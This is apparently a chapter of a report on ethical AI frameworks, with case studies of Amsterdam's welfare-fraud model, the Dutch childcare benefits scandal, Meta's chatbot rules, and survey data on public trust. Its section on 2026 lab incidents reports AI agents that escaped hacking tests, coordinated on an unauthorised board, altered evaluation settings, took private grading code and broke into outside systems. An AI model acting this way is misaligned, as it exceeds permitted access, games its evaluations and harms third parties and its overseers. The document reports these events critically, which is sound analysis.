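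In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) looked for signs of the practice in OpenAI's public writing up to July 2025. Only 16 of 424 articles on the company's website used "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 such words appeared seven times, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times. Of 52 research articles the company had tagged "Ethics & Safety", seven mentioned ethics in the text.

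Wilfley and colleagues argue that this vocabulary draws attention away from questions of justice. The word counts are weak evidence of ethics washing, because a company that wanted to profit from the word would presumably use it more often, and because they cannot show whether OpenAI changed a product after a review.

Deng and colleagues cite a better-documented precedent from American employment law. After anti-discrimination laws were passed, many employers set up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of care, even where the employers' practices stayed the same. The claim-scoring supplier might similarly ignore its reviewers' comments and still show a judge the review form as evidence of care. Reviewers can also approve something they should have stopped, as Meta's reviewers did with rules for its chatbots.

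Critics also point to teams that companies have closed. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, although it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control very powerful AI, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever and had just resigned, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products.

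These closures show that such teams exist only as long as managers want them to. They are weaker evidence that products get less review, since a company can move reviewers into product teams and go on reviewing. To tell whether review had declined, an outsider would need to know how many launches the company reviewed, delayed or changed before and after the closure.

Defenders of internal review reply that insiders can find faults that nobody else can. Raji and colleagues note that outside auditors often see only a system's outputs, because companies protect their training data and unfinished models as trade secrets. The supplier's reviewers could discover that investigators in another city had concentrated on single parents when they chose the 40,000 claims in the training data. An outsider might notice the resulting bias years later without learning its source.

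This is a good reason to have internal reviewers, but it doesn't answer the critics, who doubt that companies act on what their reviewers find. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share their employer's interests and suggest that the documents from a review could also help outside auditors. If the city's contract gave its auditor access to the history of design decisions, the auditor could see when the supplier learned of the bias against single parents and who decided to sell the software anyway.

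## Case reports from Amsterdam, the Dutch tax office, Meta and the AI labs

Case reports can cover effects on people that interviews with reviewers seldom reach, because a journalist, regulator or court may trace one system from its design to its consequences. The organisations in the four cases had very different safeguards, and only Amsterdam's caught the fault before the system went into general use.

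### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam wanted software to do almost the same job as the claim-scoring software in the invented city. Amsterdam's caseworkers read every application for welfare and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases, which would save a projected €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

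These figures come from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of the main article from an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the magazine MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports published the underlying data analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

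The city did most of what ethical AI frameworks recommend. It chose a type of model that lets staff trace scores to particular facts about an applicant, and gave it 15 such facts, including assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that can stand in for them, such as postcodes. Staff assessed the likely effects on privacy and human rights. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city promised in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, that one employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate it if necessary, and a third would make the decision.

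Amsterdam also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. After the council's comments, the city used fewer facts about applicants and dropped age. But the council still considered the algorithm disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In March 2022 it asked the city to discontinue the experiment, but the city went ahead with it.

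#### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city decided that a fair model would wrongly flag the same share of applicants in every group:

wrongly flagged share = applicants wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants in the group

Lighthouse Reports compared this measure with three others, using results from the city's first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
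| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Among people with nothing to investigate, share that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Among people it flagged, share with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags on their applications were more often mistakes.

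No correction could have made all four measures equal. The city's measure is the third one multiplied by the share of the group with nothing to investigate, which the figures imply was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others:

0.53 × 25.9% ≈ 13.7%

0.40 × 43.9% ≈ 17.7%

As long as those two shares differ, the figures on the city's measure and the figures on the third measure cannot both be equal unless the model makes no false accusations. The city chose its measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. A city that cared more about people with correct applications might have chosen the third.

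#### The bias before and after correction

Amsterdam tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

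The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Engineers then changed the weights in the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. They gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality who had merited an investigation and more weight to those who had not. This weakened the link the model had learned between migrants' circumstances and incorrect applications, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The bias against men remained, and on the table's third measure the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

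In internal tests, the corrected model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, still warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes.

#### The pilot

In the summer of 2023, Amsterdam used the corrected model on almost 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

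| | First model | Corrected model in tests | Corrected model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Non-Dutch applicants | Neither group | Dutch applicants |
| Whom it wrongly flagged more often, by sex | Men | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Compared with caseworkers | More biased against migrants | More accurate | More investigations, with about the same chance of finding a problem |

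Lighthouse Reports thinks the extra investigations came from a threshold set too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flag only about 7% of applicants. The city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Chance may account for some of the gap between men and women. As an invented example, suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, about 22% more. A model equally likely to wrongly flag men and women would still produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. A pilot of 1,600 people is therefore small for detecting bias, and even less adequate for ruling it out. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. His team wanted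 about 12 more months of testing.

The reporters also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city had missed this because its bias analysis did not cover parenthood. To protect applicants' privacy, the reporters wrote the tests and city staff ran them, returning only totals. When staff reran parts of the city's own analysis, they could not reproduce every figure, although the overall results were much the same.

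In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. He later explained that an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been hard to defend. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

#### Two readings

For critics, the case shows that a careful process can't fix a bad idea. De Zwart says the city used every responsible-AI tool and still continued with something fundamentally wrong. The Participation Council had asked the city to stop 20 months before it did, while the official and professional reviewers had all approved. Elected city council members heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, worried that the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as whether the city should profile welfare applicants at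 all.

Others think the process worked, because the city decided in advance what it would measure, found that the model was neither fair nor useful, and ended the project before it could affect all of Amsterdam's applicants.

Both readings fit the facts. The process did not produce a fair system, but it led the city to stop, which limited the harm. The useful parts were the bias test, which exposed problems in the first model, and the pilot, which exposed problems in the second. There is little sign that the approvals protected anyone. Without the pilot, the city would have had a corrected model, good test results and many endorsements, so it would have had every reason to launch.

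Stopping Smart Check did not make the welfare office fair either, because applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the system, found that hard to accept. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

Amsterdam's documentation still does not reflect the pilot's results. The city last changed its Algorithm Register entry in September 2025. It lists the model there as out of use, but still states that the model selects applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally. The summary of Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the Participation Council with "valuable input", though the council's main input was a request to stop.

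### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam was so careful partly because of what had happened at the national tax office. The office pays childcare benefits to about 583,000 households in advance and works out later what they were entitled to. In 2013 it began using a model that scored applications from 0 to 1 by how closely they resembled past incorrect ones. Each month, staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. A high score could delay a family's payments and lead to demands for evidence.

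That manual check was the main safeguard, but it was weak because staff could not see why the model had selected a case. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the tax office did not assess the human rights risks before using the model, and that responsibility for oversight was fragmented. The office also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases.

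Nationality was one of several dozen facts the model used. Not being a Dutch citizen raised a parent's score, but was not enough by itself to produce a high one. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, documents this in its 2020 report on the tax office's handling of nationality, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The office also kept records it didn't need of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, but did not feed them into the model. It also used nationality when it searched for organised fraud. The authority judged the use of nationality in the model and in those searches discriminatory.

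The tax office dropped nationality from the model in October 2018. The office said retraining had shown that nationality no longer helped predict errors. If it had still helped, the office might have kept it.

#### What happened to families

After an official labelled a parent a fraudster, the rules caused most of the harm. The tax office could reclaim everything it had paid, which could be tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a late contribution to childcare costs. If parents owed more than €3,000, the office also automatically labelled them as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and they then could not pay in instalments. Some families lost their homes. When parents asked what they had done wrong, the office often did not answer.

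Nobody knows exactly how many families it harmed. The Pulitzer Center article reports nearly 35,000 wrongly accused parents over six years. According to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), 69,577 parents had applied for compensation by the end of 2025 and officials had recognised 43,753 as victims, with an average award of about €40,400. The total paid was more than €1.7 billion, according to answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

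Even the official count is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the story. The state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, called the report incorrect and incomplete in a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the records show which letters the tax office sent but not how parents responded, and she refused to reassess everyone, so outsiders are unlikely to settle the question.

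These figures cover everyone harmed by the tax office's childcare benefit policies, so they don't measure how many families the model harmed. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. A bias test like Amsterdam's could have exposed the role of nationality, but Dutch parents would still have faced the same penalties for a missing signature.

#### How it came to light

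In 2016 and 2017 four advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble, and the National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's harsh treatment of parents. In April 2017 someone tipped off the data protection authority about the records of second nationalities and suggested that the tax office checked foreign parents more often.

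When the authority asked the tax office, it replied in July 2017 that it held no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Almost two years later, after the scandal had become public, the director of the benefits department admitted that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. After visiting the office and seizing internal documents, the authority published its findings in July 2020, about seven years after the model came into use.

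In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawfully handling nationality data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti raised the ruling in parliament eight days later, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026). The tax office sent the authority a plan for testing its selection tools only in December 2025, after what the authority calls an urgent request (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026).

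### Meta's rules for chatbots

Nobody had properly reviewed the Dutch tax office's model, but Meta's faulty chatbot rules did go through review. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved them, according to Reuters (August 2025) in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*. The rules, set out in an internal document of more than 200 pages, told staff and contractors which replies to treat as acceptable when they trained the company's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

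Meta's rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. They also set limits on such conversations, so the reviewers had not overlooked the subject. Someone had decided what to allow, and Meta could not defend that decision once the public heard about it. Another rule allowed chatbots to make false statements about real people if they added that the statements were untrue.

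A reporter, rather than a reviewer, found the problem after Reuters obtained the document. When Reuters sent questions, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children. A spokesperson said the passages were errors and inconsistent with the company's policies. Meta left unchanged some other passages that Reuters had asked about, and declined to share the new version.

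US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the story appeared. Later that month, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers and would limit which AI characters teenagers could use.

The document is good evidence of what Meta permitted, but it can't show how often chatbots talked to children in this way. Finding that out would require testing the chatbots or seeing the company's logs. The document also doesn't explain why the reviewers agreed. They may have lacked time or authority, as reviewers in other companies often do, but the absence of an ethics team is an unlikely explanation, since a chief ethicist was among those who approved.

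### AI agents that left their tests

In the 2026 incidents, the testing itself was at fault. AI companies test how well their models can hack, partly to judge whether they are safe to release. The tests are supposed to run in closed environments, where an agent can attack only targets the testers have set up.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of such a test and broke into the model library Hugging Face. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI also reported that on 19 July five agents, building on other agents' work, had run commands on its research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

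METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most seemed to want to find out how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers, so guarding the answers more closely would not have removed the main motive.

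Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where anyone could have downloaded it.

The configuration error explains only part of what happened. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with what its developers want, but found no attempt at concealment. Both the closed environment and the models' training had therefore failed as safeguards. Anthropic was assessing its own models, although its findings were unflattering.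 British government testers reported a further incident, which the assessment does not cover.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026). Four developers have had such incidents, so one team's carelessness cannot explain them all.

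California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. No court has ruled yet. A trial could reveal who at OpenAI approved the test and what they knew about its weaknesses, which the published reports leave open.

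By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month. Some lawyers think a research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers such tests. If they are right, the Act would apply to a model's release but not to the tests before it, during which the break-ins occurred.

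### Which safeguard caught the fault, and how late

| Case | Safeguards that missed the fault | What exposed it | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Approval by privacy officials and consultants | The city's bias test, then its pilot | The first bias before launch; the second after almost 1,600 applications |
| Dutch tax office | Manual checks by staff who could not see the reasons for a score | Tip-offs, the ombudsman, reporters, parliament and the data protection authority | Four years after launch for the first tip-off, seven for the authority's findings |
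| Meta | Approval by legal, policy and engineering staff and the chief ethicist | Reuters, which obtained the rules | After the rules had come into use |
| AI labs | Closed test environments and the models' training | The break-ins themselves, followed by the companies' reports and METR's investigation | After agents had entered outside systems |

In all four cases, the people who approved a plan on paper missed the fault or accepted it. Amsterdam did better because it also measured what the model did, first without affecting anyone and then on a limited scale. The tax office could have run the same kind of test in 2013, since it already knew each applicant's nationality.

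Rotterdam also used a model to look for welfare fraud. It told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Reporters found in 2023 that the model was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch, and the city eventually suspended it. Both cities' models were biased, but Amsterdam looked for bias and found it earlier. The cities differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

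Outsiders mattered even where the internal safeguards worked. Amsterdam's Participation Council could not stop the project, but it doubted the model from the start. The tax office gave its regulator a false answer and corrected it only when the regulator persisted. Under a framework that relies on an organisation's own replies, the inquiry would probably have ended in July 2017.

We can't tell from these cases how often ethical AI frameworks succeed, because reporters and regulators mostly hear about failures. Suppose 100 cities build biased models, reviewers in 80 of them quietly correct the bias, and reporters expose half of the other 20. The public would read ten stories about failure, the same number as if reviewers had corrected none of the models and reporters had exposed one in ten.

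Amsterdam is a partial exception. The reporters did not choose it because its pilot had failed, since they requested the records in January 2023, before anyone knew how the pilot would turn out. But according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city handed over the material at once because it was confident that it had built a fair system, whereas other agencies had resisted for months or years. A city that shares its records so readily is probably more careful than most.

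Some failures are also missing from the record, because people may never notice a bias they don't test for. Parents in Amsterdam's pilot would not have known that the model wrongly flagged them more often if reporters had not asked the city to count the errors.

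## Surveys of public trust and experiments with trust labels

Most people never learn whether software like the Dutch tax office's model has assessed them wrongly, so their opinion of AI comes from other sources, such as the news, their jobs and the chatbots they use. Pollsters measured that opinion often in 2026, especially in the United States, and found it mostly negative.

Americans' views of AI also worsened during the year, as Park (2026) reports in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Pew surveyed 5,273 American adults from 12 to 18 October. More of them than in earlier surveys worried that AI was moving too fast. The share who expected AI to harm the environment and schools over the next 20 years rose sharply, and young adults accounted for most of the increase.

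### How the question changes the answer

Survey answers can shift when pollsters change a few words, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that asked about AI in different ways. Three of them show how much the wording matters.

| Survey | Sample | What people chose between | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 3,488 adults, 22–28 June 2026 | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | 52% | 9% |
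| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults, 19–23 March 2026 | AI will do more harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and the Washington Post | 2,545 adults, 9–13 October 2026 | How good or bad AI is for society | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |

In Pew's survey, 37% took the middle answer. Most of the gap between the 34% from March and the 9% from June probably comes from the choice of answers, not from a collapse in enthusiasm over three months. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. In Pew's, the ratio was more than five to one, compared with about two to one in 2021, when Pew's introduction to the question was slightly different.

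Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and got 3%.

Randomly recruited panels can also be biased. In Pew's October survey, 88% of the panel members it contacted took part, according to Park (2026), in *Methodology*. The response rate was 3% when it included everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. The margin of error, 1.5 percentage points, covers only random sampling error. If people who distrust institutions also tend to refuse surveys, Pew's figures could understate distrust, and adjusting the sample for age or education might not correct this.

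Concern about AI is different from a lack of trust in it. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He would be more concerned if the trucks worked better, so a poll can show rising concern about AI even as trust in the machines grows.

### Technology, makers and regulators

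Surveys that ask about one party at a time come closer to measuring trust. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports three such results from a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February.

| Subject | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | Its effect on society over the next 20 years | 40% negative, 16% positive, 31% equally both |
| Its makers | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
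| The regulator | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% had little or none |

Americans thus had even less confidence in the government than in the companies it is supposed to regulate, but about eight in ten told the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% in the same poll disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

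Knowing more about AI seems to go with higher hopes for the technology, but not with much more trust in the companies that sell it. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew found that 55% of American AI experts had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that 84% of experts expected AI to improve medical care over 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. For schools, the figures were 61% and 24%.

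Britons also have a poor opinion of the companies. Three in five say they are not fans of the AI giants, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, October 2026). People who dislike a company can still rely on its chatbot for tasks such as finding a recipe.

Some survey questions about trust are too general to guide decisions. In November the polling firm YouGov asked Americans, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, YouGov, 2026). A respondent who trusts these leaders to build capable models but not to report an accident would have to average the two judgments into one answer. The answers also show only how trustworthy the leaders seem to respondents.

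People's openness to AI in health care depends on the task. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, used the same June survey of 3,488 adults. They found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI for work such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Of the tasks Pew listed, people were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance claims, even if a human reviewed its work.

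Of the tasks on that list, deciding insurance claims is the most like scoring benefit claims. People may doubt that software can judge a claim, or they may suspect that an insurer would set it up to reject their claims. Making the model more accurate would address only the first doubt. The city in the running example would need to ask its claimants about both.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans most trusted independent experts from outside both government and the AI industry to regulate AI. This seems to support the independent certifier that Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose. However, "independent experts" is an appealing description, and people might trust a specific organisation less once they knew who funded it or had seen it make a mistake.

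### Differences between countries

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, is the largest international comparison. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the turn of 2025. They found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, including 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones.

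Countries where people trust AI more also tend to use it more at work. In Stanford HAI's chart for 2025, India and Nigeria rank highest on both measures, while the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Germany are low on both. This comparison can't show which causes the other, and both may depend on something else, such as the age of the workforce.

Performance does not easily explain why people in poorer countries report more trust in AI systems than people in richer ones. People in Germany and Nigeria can use many of the same chatbots, which tend to handle German better than Yoruba or Hausa, so if trust depended only on accuracy, Germans would trust them more. However, someone who lives hours from a doctor may get more value from the same chatbot than someone near a clinic, and could reasonably depend on it more. Online surveys in poorer countries also tend to reach people who are more educated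 and more urban than the general population, which could exaggerate the difference in trust.

### More use without more trust

In the United States, chatbot use has grown but trust in AI companies has not. Pew found that 33% of adults had used a chatbot in 2024 and that 49% used one in February 2026. Pew changed the question between the two surveys, so the true increase may differ somewhat. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in AI companies stayed at 59%.

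Work is one of the main reasons people use chatbots. In February, 38% of employed Americans told Pew that they used them for tasks at work. Some of them may do so because their employer bought the software and expects them to use it, which would make their use weak evidence of trust.

Young adults use AI heavily but are also the most pessimistic about it. Americans under 50 are about twice as likely as older Americans to use ChatGPT. Among those under 30, 48% expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

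Many users know that the systems make mistakes. The share of Americans who get news from chatbots has risen since 2025, yet 57% of these users say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Continuing to use such a source can be sensible if people check whatever matters, but they often seem not to. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it.

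These trends weaken a common official argument for ethical AI. Australia's assurance framework treats community trust as a key to adoption, but Americans adopted chatbots quickly without gaining confidence in the companies behind them. Trust may matter more for systems that people can refuse or that need a vote in parliament.

### Have frameworks changed opinion?

In Navigator Research's October 2026 survey, 66% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, wanted more regulation of AI. That was six points more than in December 2025. Another 12% wanted less. In the 47-country study, 83% said they would be more willing to trust AI systems that came with assurances such as human oversight and reliability monitoring.

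Such answers show what people find reasonable and may be a good argument for passing a law, but they don't show that trust would rise afterwards. People who say they would trust a system more if someone checked it are predicting their reaction to a check they have never seen, and people are bad at predicting their own reactions. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, for example, what students said about following a bad assistant did not match what they had just done.

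Another approach is to check whether trust changed after frameworks came into force. This is difficult, as Pew's figures from 2024 and 2026 show.

| Little or no confidence in | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI: Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| The government to regulate AI: Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to use AI responsibly: Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Companies to use AI responsibly: Democrats | 59% | 65% |

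Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden between the two surveys, and supporters of each party apparently judged the government's ability to regulate AI partly by who was running it. The 20-point shift among Democrats is far larger than one would expect from a voluntary standard that few respondents have heard of. The figure for companies stayed at 59% overall, but it fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats.

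State laws allow a cleaner comparison. California's SB 53 took effect a month before Pew's February survey, so researchers could compare the change in Californians' trust with the change in other states. But California has roughly 12% of the country's people, so a survey of Pew's size would include about 600 Californians. With samples of that size before and after the law, trust in California would have to change by about six points more than in other states before chance became an unlikely explanation, and the surveys could miss a smaller effect.

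### Experiments with labels and safeguards

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide who sees a label or a promise. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on labels that tell the public an AI system has passed an audit. The researchers interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. In the survey, a label raised both trust and willingness to use AI, and the effect was larger in high-stakes scenarios than in low-stakes ones. In the interviews, the researchers found that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection but did less to ease worries about poor performance, which claimants have most reason to worry about.

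*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment, was less favourable to labels. It found that seals generally did not change participants' trust in an AI system, and increased it only among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals based on verification of the system, although they understood that kind least.

If this result holds more widely, a seal mostly raises trust among people who already trust its issuer. A seal from the American government might then do little to reassure the 67% who doubt that the government can regulate AI, and Democrats and Republicans might react to it differently after each election. However, people who trust certifiers may be more trusting in general, and researchers can't rule this out by randomly assigning people to trust an institution.

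Promises of human oversight have had a clearer effect on trust. *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (Aoki, 2021) reports an online experiment in Japan about AI that draws up nursing care plans. People trusted the plans more if they read that humans still took part in the decision. The Dutch tax office could truthfully have given parents the same assurance, but its manual check was too weak to justify any trust that resulted.

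Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested two kinds of openness about algorithms in public officials' decisions, using scenarios in which an authority refused a visa or suspected someone of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised trust more than making the algorithm accessible to outsiders, and some of the added trust went to the human official. The effects varied between the scenarios. For the city, this suggests that a clear reason in the letter would reassure claimants more than an entry in a public register. The register might still do more to improve the software, because experts could use it to look for faults.

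*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people or organisations that disclosed their use of AI were consistently trusted less than those that kept quiet about it. Students' trust was about 16% lower in a professor who disclosed grading with AI, and clients' trust was about 20% lower in a graphic designer who disclosed using it. The effect was the same whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People who kept quiet lost even more trust if someone else exposed them.

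A law that requires disclosure could therefore lower trust and still do good. The students who knew nothing about the grading trusted their professor more because they lacked a fact they considered important. Silence keeps average trust higher, at least until someone finds out, but disclosure may make people's trust fit the facts better, unless students overreact to harmless uses of AI.

### Can people spot an empty label?

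None of these results shows that people can tell a well-founded label from an unfounded one. Scharowski and colleagues studied systems that existed only in scenarios, so the systems' labels could be neither right nor wrong. To test whether people can tell the difference, researchers would have to show participants one label that an auditor had awarded after tests on real claims and another that the supplier had bought, explain how each was obtained, and see whether trust differed.

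A survey about privacy policies suggests that people may assume a published policy protects them, whatever it says. In 2014, Pew found that 52% of American internet users believed that posting a privacy policy ensures that a company keeps all their information confidential, though the policy may say that the company sells the data.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which thirty people used a program that recommended food. Some got a real explanation of its advice, some got a sentence that sounded like an explanation but contained no information, and the rest got no explanation. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, so the result is better treated as a warning than as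 an established finding.

### When a rise in trust is good news

Suppose people come across 200 AI systems, 100 sound and 100 unsound. A certifier labels 100 of the 200, and people rely on 70% of the labeled systems and 40% of the unlabeled ones. The table shows what happens if the certifier chooses carefully, at random, or so badly that most labels go to unsound systems.

| Labels | Sound systems people rely on | Unsound systems people rely on | Total |
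|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Careful: 90 on sound systems, 10 on unsound | 67 | 43 | 110 |
| Random: 50 on each | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| Bad: 30 on sound systems, 70 on unsound | 49 | 61 | 110 |

All three labels raise reliance by the same amount, from 80 systems to 110, so a researcher who measured only that increase would call each label a success. Of the 30 additional systems, 27 are sound with the careful label, but only 9 are with the bad one.

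*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of such seals, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. This is a case of adverse selection, as in the market for lemons. TRUSTe did little to verify applicants, so dubious sites could get the seal as easily as honest ones, and they had the most to gain from looking respectable.

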